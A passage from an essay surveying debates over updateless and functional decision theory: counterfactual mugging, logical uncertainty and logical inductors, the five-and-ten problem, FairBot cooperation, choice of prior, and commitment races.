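The disagreement might be partly verbal. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* holds that decision theories specify which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A reader objected that this was an attempt to win by definition.

Separating these questions removes most of the conflict. Refusing has the best consequences after heads, paying is the policy with the highest ex ante value, and someone building an agent that will meet such predictors should build one that pays. Chappell and Schwarz could accept all three claims. But the agent in front of the predictor still has to pay or refuse, and separating the questions doesn't tell it whether to choose the act with the best consequences or follow the policy with the highest ex ante value.

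The builder's question doesn't automatically favour UDT either, because a builder can change what an agent wants instead of how it decides. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma against a clone, the prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose a CDT agent cares about the clone's sentence as much as its own. If the clone stays silent, staying silent gives a total of two years and confessing gives ten. If the clone confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and the CDT agent cooperates. Similarly, a CDT agent who is too proud to give in will refuse blackmail. Schwarz would build agents like these for a world like ours, where he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never comes up.

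A defender of FDT replied that this blurs the distinction between goals and strategies. The defender compared thought experiments to the small tests programmers run on software, and said a decision theory passes if its strategy gets the highest score. Schwarz responded that we first have to decide what counts as passing. If the score is what an agent gets in its actual situation, FDT fails in the blackmail case.

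### Updating on one's own existence

Schwarz is certain that he is real. Fallenstein, who along with Soares described counterfactual blackmail, doubts that an agent should rely on such certainty.

Suppose the toss took place a million years ago, and that after the opposite result the predictor would have made the sky green. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so committing to pay has never looked worthwhile to anyone. Fallenstein once took this as a reason to refuse, but later came to favor paying. Had the coin landed the other way, the people who grew up under a blue sky would never have existed, but the predictor could still have worked out what they would do and acted on it. These merely possible people would reason "I am having experiences, so I exist" exactly as real people do. Real people can't update on their existence without the merely possible ones doing the same, and the choices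 those possible people then make may leave real people much worse off. Fallenstein claims only that we can't yet rule out such merely possible experiences, not that they probably exist.

The other half of the argument is a case in which updating gives a plainly bad result. An agent wakes in 2100 and gets a button that does nothing except hurt whoever presses it. A very reliable predictor explains that it hands over the button in only two situations: humanity is flourishing and the predictor expects the agent to press, or humanity has died out and the predictor expects the agent not to press.

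Suppose humanity's survival is worth 1,000 points and has a prior probability of one half. Pressing loses 1 point, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time.

| Policy | Probability of survival, given the button | Posterior value | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 99% | 989 | 499.5 |
| Don't press | 1% | 10 | 500 |

An agent that updates on having the button, and lets that update depend on its policy, will press. It acts as if hurting itself could save humanity, although humanity's chance of survival is one half under either policy. Pressing only affects the worlds in which the agent gets the button, and in those worlds the agent loses a point by pressing.

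Fallenstein also tried a gentler form of updating, in which the agent keeps its prior but assigns zero value to any world where it doesn't face this choice. The agent still presses the button, because it gets the button half the time under either policy, so the comparison doesn't change. This form also oddly depends on where zero is set, since adding the same number of points to every real outcome can change whether the agent would bring itself into existence.

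The case is less damaging to CDT. A CDT agent holding the button treats humanity's fate as fixed and sees that pressing can only hurt, so it doesn't press. As in evidential blackmail, the trouble comes from combining updating with treating one's choice as evidence about the world. Fallenstein's button is therefore a strong reason for EDT agents to stop updating, but it gives Schwarz, who defends CDT, very little reason to do so.

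### Do updateless agents really do better?

Whether CDT or FDT agents do better depends on what we count. Anyone who sees two full transparent boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz can say that CDT agents do better in that situation. FDT agents do better if we also count how often each kind of agent finds both boxes full. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this, but notes that somebody might just as well set out to punish FDT agents.

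Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim of an advantage for their theory to fair problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves or would behave in the dilemma. Schwarz doubts that anyone can define fairness without favouring one theory. Defenders of causal decision theory could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control.

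He adds that FDT agents consider what would follow if FDT in general recommended an act, which can go badly when other people respond to the theory rather than to the agent. In an example that grew out of a reader's comment, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, then asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she had been reading about FDT before paying him, and would have paid only $10 if she had concluded that it recommends keeping the money. An FDT agent would return the $9, since $20 − $9 = $11 is more than $10, whereas a CDT agent would keep all $20.

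In another of Schwarz's cases, someone who would be miserable as a parent has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT recommends having children, because otherwise this person would probably not exist. A CDT agent stays childless and is happier. Critics of the example answered that the father's situation can't have been the same, and that the CDT agent faces a different problem because its existence isn't at stake.

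Dai's own example doesn't depend on anyone having strange motives. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a few CDT agents live among a majority of updateless agents. Everyone knows how many CDT agents there are, but not which agents they are. Randomly drawn pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 10% of a large population follow CDT, and the payoffs are those in Soares and Fallenstein's version.

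| Agent | Against an updateless agent (90%) | Against a CDT agent (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless, cooperates | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| CDT, defects | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |

The updateless agents can't improve on 1.8 by defecting, because they reason alike and would all defect and get 1. If the share of CDT agents is *c*, an updateless agent gets 2 − 2*c* by cooperating, which is more than 1 as long as *c* is below one half. When the updateless agents cooperate, a CDT agent gets 3 − 2*c*, one point more than they do.

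A CDT agent in this position has good reason not to become updateless, which weakens the argument from self-modification. Everyone would still do better following updateless theory than CDT, since a population of updateless agents averages 2 points and a population of CDT agents averages 1. The CDT agent's advantage doesn't come simply from being in the minority, because a lone updateless agent among CDT agents defects like everyone else and gets the same 1 point.

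One reader attributed the result to group loyalty, arguing that if two groups each coordinate to maximise their own average, the smaller one can defect without much loss. Dai was not convinced that updateless agents care about one another in this way, since one would exploit another if it could do so without consequences.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that no theory could win everywhere. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Any sensible agent swerves against a rock that always goes straight, so the rock does better against that agent than a copy of the agent would. Dai thought this less puzzling, because a rock is not a decision theory.

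Kosoy then sketched a process she calls infra-Bayesian haggling. Each agent starts by trying for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee what its members still demand. That group settles on its strategy while the others go on haggling. In a three-player version of Dai's game, identical hagglers all cooperate. If one player lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, they may cooperate while it defects. So a CDT agent could turn itself into a slow haggler and lose nothing by giving up CDT.

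If this works, the CDT agent no longer has a reason to avoid the change. But three hagglers that lower their demands at very different speeds may all end up defecting. Kosoy described the work as half-baked and corrected some of her first claims during the exchange. Dai found the answer plausible if the mathematics holds up, but would be unhappy if the choice of prior, which affects how fast an agent gives way, turned out to be arbitrary. Kosoy thinks the choice is partly subjective, because different priors do well in different worlds.

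### Does functional decision theory endorse itself?

In June 2025 the LessWrong contributor jackmastermind used the self-modification argument against FDT. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, somebody copies an agent, randomly makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate, and tells each its role. The copies then play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard always gets one point more than an inmate would in the same position. An agent that hears of the game beforehand has an even chance of either role.

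| Choices | Inmate's payoff | Guard's payoff | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Only the inmate cooperates | −5 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Only the guard cooperates | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under the published formula for FDT, the guard considers changing only what FDT outputs for a guard. The inmate's output is a separate node in the graph, so the guard treats it as fixed and defects, which gives the guard a better outcome whatever the inmate does. The inmate reasons the same way, so both defect. Adding a shared computation that feeds into both nodes doesn't help, because the agent cuts the arrows into its own node when it evaluates an act. An agent that expected this game would therefore commit to cooperating in either role instead of following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves hold that a theory is a weak candidate if it advises agents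 to change how they decide as soon as possible.

This is the problem Dai found in UDT1, and it has the same solution. A reader pointed to a footnote in the FDT paper about a version that chooses a whole policy, and jackmastermind agreed that the objection doesn't apply to this version.

Choosing policies makes no difference in Dai's mixed population, where the updateless agents already follow the best policy they can share. They would also keep their code, since each expects the others to make the same changes it does. The CDT agents don't want to change either, so neither group would switch to a different decision theory.

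## Should the results of a calculation be treated like observations?

An agent can know exactly how to compute the trillionth digit of π and still not know whether it is even, because it hasn't done the computation. This is called logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, since a consistent prior gives probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms, including the digit's value. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the problem as how to assign "something like probabilities" to statements that an agent hasn't yet proved or disproved.

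Even an updateless agent has to calculate before it can choose. If it finishes a calculation partway through a problem, it could simply believe the result, or it could treat the result like the outcome of a coin flip, as one of several possible inputs that its policy has to cover.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of π

Dai raised the question in 2012 with a bargaining problem. A predictor puts a paperclip maximiser in control of the universe if the millionth digit of π is odd, and a staple maximiser if it is even. Whichever is in control can make 10^10 of what it wants or 10^20 of what the other wants. Before either has calculated the digit, both gain from agreeing that whichever is in control will make what the other wants, because each then has an even chance of getting 10^20 instead of an even chance of getting 10^10. The problem is whether the paperclip maximiser should still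 make staples once it learns that the digit is odd and that it is in control.

Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, turned this into counterfactual mugging with the digit in place of the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for the $100, and if it is odd, the $10,000 is on offer. The agent must settle on a decision algorithm before it can calculate the digit, but it will be able to calculate it once it hears the offer. If even and odd are equally likely, paying has an ex ante value of $4,950, as with a coin. But while an agent that has seen a coin land heads can still describe a consistent world in which it landed tails, an agent that has proved the digit is even would be paying for the sake of a logically impossible world.

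Slepnev's argument for paying goes as follows.

1. An AI has to write a program that will face this game, and the AI keeps whatever the program wins or loses.
2. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to.
3. All that matters about the program is whether it pays. Writing it therefore amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.

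The bet is worth taking if the AI's probability for odd is above about 1%, so an AI willing to bet on digits of π will write a program that pays even when the program has a proof that the digit is even. If the AI would refuse to pay in the program's place, it has a reason to build a successor unlike itself, which is the inconsistency UDT was supposed to remove. Slepnev concluded that the AI seems to need a fixed "logical prior" over mathematical statements. He found this startling and asked whether there was any way to avoid it.

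The 1% threshold also shows how much the agent's choice depends on its prior. An agent that already knew the digit was even would assign odd a probability of zero and refuse, and it would be following UDT just as faithfully. The problem doesn't specify how much arithmetic the agent's prior includes, whereas the coin version specifies the odds.

One reader objected that the predictor's question has no answer. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after checking the digit and finding it even, but an agent that checks correctly finds it odd. A possible fix from the discussion is for the predictor to compare the lengths of proofs. Anything follows from a false premise, so if the digit is odd, both "if it is even, the agent pays" and "if it is even, the agent refuses" can be proved. One proof may only require reading the agent's program, while the other requires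 calculating the digit, and the predictor uses the shorter proof. This fails if the mathematical fact is easier to prove than anything about the agent. One participant thought this didn't matter, since nobody would have agreed in advance to a bet on a fact as plain as 1 = 1.

Another reader thought that the case for ignoring observations doesn't extend to proofs. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and learns only where it is in that collection when it makes an ordinary observation. A proof can change the value of every policy, because it gives the agent information about the collection itself. This reader leaned towards refusing. Others saw no real difference. One of them pointed out that if the combination of a safe depends on a mathematical fact, not knowing the fact feels just like not knowing what is in the safe.

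Somebody who knows the digits of π could also exploit the agent by offering the game only on even digits, collecting $100 each time and never paying out. One participant would therefore pay only after verifying that the predictor hadn't chosen the digit for its value. If the predictor picked the 10^10th digit only because people have ten fingers, the agent can treat the digit like a coin toss, even if it is easy to look up.

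### Easy digits and hard digits

Diffractor's *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024) compares two digits of pi in a game with a $10 payment and a $100 reward. If the predictor uses the trillionth digit, paying seems right. If it uses the third digit, which everybody knows, the agent might as well keep its money. But the decision to pay can't depend simply on what the agent knows at the time. An agent that stopped paying on each digit it memorised would do worse at these games as it got smarter, and would have reason to prefer knowing less.

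Diffractor suggests that the agent refer the question to its early self, which may think for a time proportional to the question's length. The early self might get 12 seconds for the trillionth digit and 15 for the quadrillionth, far too little to calculate either, so the agent pays. If the game instead uses a sequence that is 0 at even positions and 1 at odd ones, the early self can tell what is at position 206,892,346 as soon as it hears the number, so the agent refuses. The agent also refuses if the predictor spends months spelling out "the billionth digit" as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, because that gives the early self time to calculate the digit.

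*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) aims for a similar compromise. The agent should ignore enough mathematics to pay, but not so much that it no longer understands the problem and acts at random. Slepnev and Paul Christiano had already sketched UDT 1.5, an algorithm for choosing from a logical prior, at a MIRI workshop in 2013. Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) proposed a different prior for it, meant to make the agent endorse the ways further reasoning improves its beliefs.

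A simpler rule is to update on calculations but not on observations. An agent following this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It refuses to pay on the trillionth digit once it has the proof, but it loses little by refusing if such offers are rare. However, it also loses in a more ordinary problem.

### An agent that can predict its predictor

Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The boxes hold the usual sums, and the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses.

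| Prediction | Agent takes only B | Agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both | $0 | $1,000 |

Once the agent has worked out the prediction, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the prediction was. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. A less capable agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have taken only B and received $1,000,000.

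*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal version, based on a model of Slepnev's, in which agent and predictor both search for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound, but it searches only proofs up to a certain length. The agent looks for a proof that some act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the act in the first proof it finds.

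If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent can prove that the predictor will fill box B exactly when the agent takes only B. The agent therefore proves that taking only B yields $1,000,000, so it takes only B.

If the agent and predictor swap axioms, the agent has the longer proof search and can follow the predictor's limited search to its end. If the predictor fills box B, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If the predictor leaves box B empty, the best result the agent can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it again takes both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty. One commenter noted that the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both might be the right choice here, but still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking only B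 yields $0 and never proves that it would yield $1,000,000.

The problem resembles the transparent boxes, except that the agent gets its information from a calculation instead of through a glass lid. The agent can avoid the loss in the same way, by choosing a policy before the calculation finishes and treating the result as an input. It then compares "take only B, whatever the calculation shows" with "take both, whatever it shows". If it thinks the predictor's forecast tracks this early choice with probability *q* and is otherwise unaffected by it, taking only B gains *q* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is the better policy when *q* is above 0.1%.

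Diffractor gives an example in which a small agent will cooperate with a powerful one only if it can see that the powerful one will decide by quick, simple reasoning not to betray it. If the powerful agent instead simulates the small one in full, it finds that the small one defects, and defects too. Both could have cooperated if the powerful agent had deferred to its early, simple beliefs.

### Choosing from the beliefs of a logical inductor

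To choose early, the agent needs reasonable beliefs about calculations it hasn't finished, and a logical inductor supplies them. As Levine explains, it gives each mathematical sentence a price every day, as if the sentence were a stock, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. No trader that computes its bets reasonably quickly and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices. For example, if the price of "this digit of π is even" stayed at 0.6 for digits too distant to calculate, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling a share in each, so the prices have to approach 0.5.

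An agent can run an inductor for a fixed number of days, stop, and compare policies using that day's prices. It then treats any theorem it proves later as an input to the policy it chose. If the price of "the digit is odd" was 0.5 when it stopped, it pays in Slepnev's game even after it finds the proof.

The guarantee applies to the long run and barely constrains the prices on an early day. Choosing which day to stop on is also a problem. *Is logic epistemically appropriate?* raises the related difficulty that an agent's beliefs about mathematics may not change by Bayesian updating as it thinks. If so, its early beliefs are not a prior that already allows for everything it might later work out.

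*Universal Inductors* describes a variant that assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits, and researchers hoped to use it as a prior the agent could return to. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why this doesn't work. A short program can produce the digits of π, while a string that follows π for a long time and then departs from it takes a longer program. A powerful universal inductor therefore assigns a high probability to the correct continuation of π, whether or not it has been given any arithmetic. Its uncertainty is about which theory it is in, not about the results of calculations, so it gives almost no weight to the world where the digit came out differently.

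Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, built a test case in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). The agent takes 5 or 10 and knows a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A powerful predictor doesn't know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus provided the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. With a bonus of *R*, the best policy takes 5 on 0 and 10 on 1, and is worth

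½ × 5 + ½ × (10 + *R*) = 7.5 + *R*/2

Always taking 10 is worth 10, so the first policy is better if *R* is above 5. But an agent that learns from a logical inductor ends up almost always taking 10. When the bit is 0, the prediction doesn't matter to it, and when the bit is 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done on 0. Garrabrant compares this to keeping secrets. Somebody who has no secret today may still refuse to answer questions, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one, and poker players face the same problem.

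Diffractor's 2024 post addresses a more technical obstacle. The agent's future self may ask its early self about any of an enormous number of situations, so the early self must be able to calculate a price when asked, rather than store a list of them. But in the standard construction, a trader's bet on one sentence can depend on the price of any other, so the inductor has to calculate all of the day's prices together.

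The proposed solution arranges sentences in an infinitely tall hotel, with all sentences of length *n* on floor *n*. A trader starts on the ground floor and carries its money up. On each floor, it can base its bets only on prices from that floor and those below, from that day or earlier, and then decides how much money to leave there and how much to take up. Each price therefore depends on finitely many others, so the early self can calculate it on request. Traders also can't overspend, because a trader's budget on each floor is the money it brought up or had left there the day before.

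Some problems remain. Traders can no longer correct the price of a short sentence by looking at longer ones, which rules out some Dutch book arguments, including one Diffractor had used to support UDT1.01. A trader can also push a price to an extreme with very little money if nobody bets against it. The inductor may then wrongly report that an act strongly influences a great many other situations. Diffractor thinks an auction might prevent this. Prices for extremely long sentences will also be useless, because a trader that moves money to them waits a very long time to get it back. The agent therefore needs some way to ignore its early beliefs about the very distant future.

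### The five-and-ten problem

Even with good early beliefs, UDT has to work out what would follow if S returned Y, for every Y, including those S doesn't return. S is a fixed program, so its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, and to suppose it returned something else is to suppose a falsehood. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of logical counterfactuals, and list it and policy selection as the two most promising directions for decision theory.

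An agent can go wrong here even in a trivial choice between $5 and $10, where its utility is the amount it takes. Let F be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". Suppose the agent searches for a proof of F, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10.

1. If F has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of F is then true, since the agent gets 5. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
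3. So if F has a proof, F is true. This argument uses only the agent's program, so the agent's own axioms can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if F has a proof, then F" also proves F.

If it searches long enough, the agent therefore finds a proof of F and takes the $5. The proof is correct and F is true. But the second half of F is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what the agent would have received by taking it.

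Conditioning has the same problem. Garrabrant considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the expected utility of each sum, conditional on taking it, and takes the sum with the higher estimate. A rich trader bets that the agent will get next to nothing if it takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the inductor cancels the bet, and the trader can repeat it the next day without ever losing money. In a case this simple, the inductor would get the answer right if it respected basic logic and gave probability 1 to whatever it had already proved. The problem remains in harder cases, where the agent has to generalise from experience because it can't prove what its acts lead to.

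One remedy is for the agent to take each act at random now and then, so that such bets sometimes pay out or lose. But a single random act could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions, and random acts may have different effects from deliberate ones. Suppose the agent also receives 100 times the probability that a predictor gives to its taking the 5, and that the predictor knows no more than the agent does. If the agent takes each sum at random 1% of the time, it averages about 104 when it otherwise takes the 5, and about 11 when it otherwise takes the 10. It still learns to take the 10, because the predictor can't tell when the agent will act at random, and in those rounds the 10 always brings in 5 more than the 5.

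Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme for training an inductor to predict the results of acts, but expects it to have the same flaw. The agent's record contains only acts it took, so its predictions about acts it didn't take go untested.

FDT supposes the falsehood directly. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for calculating what would then follow. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which isn't contradictory because such agents could exist. That avoids the impossible premise, but the agent still has to decide what else would be different if it were that kind of agent. For example, the kind of agent that drinks coffee may be more likely to carry the gene for heart disease.

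### What if two agents both try to choose first?

In 2019 Demski argued that these difficulties count against the idea behind UDT and not only its details, because thinking for longer is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. A variant called UDT2 chooses among programs instead of tables of acts, and decides how long to think before it chooses. It can put off a decision by selecting a program that thinks for longer, but it has to recognise that it should, so its early beliefs must at least reflect how unreliable they are.

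Demski saw the same weakness in games. A UDT agent has the advantage over an updateful one. For example, in chicken it can settle on driving straight, and an updateful opponent that predicts this will swerve. But when two UDT agents play each other, each wants to settle on a policy before the other does, while also taking into account how the other will respond. Choosing a policy takes more thought than choosing an action, and racing to choose first leaves less time for it.

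A UDT agent can coordinate with itself across branches because all the branches share a prior, but two separate agents may have very different priors. In most accounts, players learn to expect the same outcome by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. This learning is also a form of updating, and the players may settle on a bad outcome. Slepnev replied, much as Kosoy later did to Dai, that no player is best against every opponent. Demski agreed, but wanted a theory that could at least guide an agent in games with several players, as decision theory guides an agent acting alone.

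The most precise model of cooperation between such agents is FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma. It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both find it and cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The reasoning that misled the agent with the $5 and the $10 lets these two programs cooperate.

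Demski pointed out that working out FairBot's behaviour step by step looks like a repeated game in which FairBot cooperates until the other player defects, and then never cooperates again. On this reading, even an agent that relies only on proofs is learning from a kind of experience. Demski still favoured being updateless about ordinary facts, but not about mathematics, and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

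Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised the proof-based approach in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. A real program can search only proofs up to some length, and two such FairBots cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high it must be as an open problem. FairBot also cannot use partial confidence, since it either finds a proof in time or doesn't. For an agent that must act before it has a proof, Levine suggests using the probability a logical inductor assigns to "the opponent cooperates".

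## Which prior should the agent keep, and can it still learn?

An updateless agent judges its policies by one prior, whatever it learns later. This seems safe in a thought experiment, where the problem supplies a correct prior. Outside thought experiments, the agent has to use its own prior, which may be wrong.

Suppose an agent believes that it lives in one of two worlds. In the first, to which it gives a prior probability of 90%, Nesov's predictor runs counterfactual mugging in the usual way. In the second, a contrarian predictor also asks for $100 on heads, but on tails it gives $10,000 only if it expects that the agent would have refused. Public records of past games show which world the agent is in. Before the toss, paying is worth $4,950 on average in Nesov's world and refusing is worth $0. In the contrarian's world, paying is worth −$50 on average and refusing is worth $5,000.

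The agent can use the records without updating, because a policy may assign different acts to different records. Whether it should use them depends on what Nesov's predictor rewards. In the middle column of the table, each predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing the records of that predictor's own world. In the last column, Nesov's predictor rewards only an agent that would pay no matter what the records showed.

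| Policy | Ex ante value, own world only | Ex ante value, payment required everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,450 | $4,450 |
| Always refuse | $500 | $500 |
| Pay only if the records show Nesov's predictor | $4,955 | $455 |

In the middle column, the best policy follows the records. This is ordinary learning, and an updateless agent does it as well as any other agent. In the last column, the best policy is always to pay. If the agent lives in the contrarian's world, it loses $50 per game on average, whereas refusing would have earned it $5,000. Even a thousand years of records won't change what it does, because its policy prescribes payment whatever the records show. Only a prior below 50.5% for Nesov's world would change the best policy, and nothing the agent observes can lower its prior.

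In 2024, Demski gave another example, in which an agent's prior gives a 50% chance that it will end up in a world of lizards who richly reward agents for updating. The agent finds itself on Earth, but it still refuses every counterfactual mugging there for the sake of the lizards' reward. Demski worries that the broad prior an agent needs in order to learn can include many worlds like this.

One reader replied that an ordinary Bayesian has the same trouble, since it might avoid apples all its life in the hope that a god will reward it after death. Demski thought the lizards were harder to deal with. Another reader suggested that worlds rewarding an act might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but didn't expect everything to cancel.

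### Does updateless choice take consistency too far?

Cole Wyeth, who studies idealised learning agents, argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that the choice of prior matters. The usual arguments for Bayesianism require an agent's beliefs to be consistent with each other, but consistent beliefs can still be false. Wyeth regards a prior that captures nothing about reality as a mistaken belief. Such a mistake normally does little harm, because agents with reasonable priors come to agree as evidence arrives, but an updateless agent loses that protection because it keeps judging its choices by its original prior.

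It is also unclear how early the prior should be. The strictest answer is a time before the agent existed, in case somebody examined its code when deciding whether to build it. A prior from that time contains nothing about the universe beyond what pure reason can supply. A milder answer is a time soon after the agent's creation, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth's explanation for why the agent didn't simply make its commitments then is that no agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so UDT is partly a theory about limited computing power. Keeping the early self's mathematical beliefs as well is worse, because the agent might follow a stupid strategy forever after getting some mathematics wrong once.

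Such an agent might still do well on average across Tegmark's collection of all mathematical structures. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe this collection exists, and expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete the others in it.

Wyeth would settle for son of EDT, which chooses its commitments using everything it knows at the time. In the two-world case, it could read the records first and commit to refusing if they showed it was in the contrarian's world. The drawback is that it won't pay on any coin whose result it learned before committing.

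Wyeth admits that an EDT agent that can rewrite itself might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing, and then be stuck with a bad prior, as a UDT agent would be. Wyeth blames the situation more than the theory, since letting any new agent edit its own code is dangerous. EDT also doesn't tile, meaning that an agent following it doesn't generally choose to keep following it or to build successors that do, and after many rewrites its policy might not make sense to anyone.

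Tiling is supposed to be an advantage of UDT, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, and one reader suspected that it doesn't. Suppose a person can either program an AI to take some act or let it decide a thousand years later with a vastly larger computer. The person's decision is probably correlated with those of other humans, and the AI's with those of other superintelligences. An agent that cares about such correlations may therefore not trust its later self to decide. Demski replied that every tiling result needs assumptions, and that in this case the assumption is that the world responds only to the agent's policy, not to how the agent arrives at it. In March 2025 Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT.

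In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (July 2025), Wyeth asks why we shouldn't build agents that never update, if agents that do update would rewrite themselves to stop. Wyeth answers that an agent with a reason to stop updating from now on has no reason to throw away what it already knows. Its builders know a great deal that a new agent doesn't, including which universe they live in. A UDT agent with a very broad prior gives things up in our universe to benefit universes that may not exist, which Wyeth calls a tax. Builders who care only about our universe get nothing in return. Wyeth concludes that an agent should keep updating at least until it knows more than the people who built it.

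The builders then have to stop the agent from freezing its beliefs too soon. They could deny it the ability to rewrite itself, though the agent then doesn't tile, which Wyeth can accept. They could also give it a prior that makes early rewriting look unwise, or have it trust only them to change its code.

Wyeth advises people who want to adopt UDT to use their recent beliefs as the prior, perhaps everything they know today. They would still pay in games that depend on future coin tosses. Wyeth is undecided about the case Nesov described, in which someone learns how the coin landed before hearing of the game. The choice of date is also somewhat arbitrary, since a person who adopted UDT the day before a toss would pay and one who adopted it the day after would not.

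### What does an agent lose by learning?

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on agents that are updateless about mathematics, argued in February 2024 that no general rule can determine what an agent should update on. For example, knowing a digit of π may help an agent in many situations, but if its actions depend on that digit, it can no longer coordinate with the version of itself that would have found a different digit.

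If the agent knew exactly when each benefit would matter, it could get both by using the digit when a quiz-show host asks for it and ignoring it when a predictor offers counterfactual mugging. But it usually can't list these situations in advance. It also can't learn everything first and then decide what to use, because that decision would depend on what it had learned.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that the agent can look at anything. The agent still has to decide which facts its actions should depend on, and agents with different priors will decide this differently.

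Soto also mapped the options between full updating and none. Here, an agent updates on a fact if it would act differently were the fact different. Each set of facts that an agent might ignore defines a commitment, so three facts give eight commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. An agent that ignores two facts is more updateless than one that ignores only the first of them. But we can't rank an agent that ignores only the first against one that ignores only the second, so the options form a lattice instead of a single ranking.

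The two-world case has two relevant facts, the coin and the records. Under the 90% prior, the agent should ignore only the coin if each predictor looks only at its own world, but should ignore both facts if Nesov's predictor requires payment everywhere. A real agent faces an endless list of facts, most of which it hasn't thought of. It can only commit to a program that decides which facts to ignore as they come up, and studying that program to see what it would ignore is already learning.

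### Commitment races

Agents are under the most pressure to stop learning when other agents are watching. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that consequentialist agents want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too early can be disastrous.

In a version of the game of chicken, a driver loses 1 by swerving while the other goes straight, loses 10 in a crash, and loses nothing by going straight while the other swerves. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, unless the other has done the same. If the chance that the other has done the same is *c*, the expected payoff of committing is −10*c*, which is better than a certain loss of 1 when *c* is below 10%. Two drivers who each put *c* at 5% expect a payoff of −0.5 from committing, so both throw away their wheels, crash, and lose 10.

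More thought might have corrected the 5%, but Soto points out that thinking is also dangerous. A driver who works out that the other will go straight has every reason to swerve, and an opponent who foresees this will go straight. Each driver therefore has a motive to commit before thinking about the other, when it knows least.

Soto compares early commitment to betting everything on one's prior. Gamblers who bet less tend to last longer, so agents that keep updating might outlast those that don't, unless they lose most of their resources to threats. Soto thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

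### Revising the prior after thinking of something new

An early commitment can go wrong because the agent never considered a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a fix for this case in *Open-minded updatelessness* and illustrate it with the same game of chicken.

A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making hers. A normal predictor forecasts her policy perfectly and responds in its own interest. If she would go straight whatever it did, it swerves and she loses nothing. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. With a prior probability *p* that the predictor is crazy, her two main policies are worth:

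Always go straight: −10*p*

Swerve if the predictor goes straight: −1

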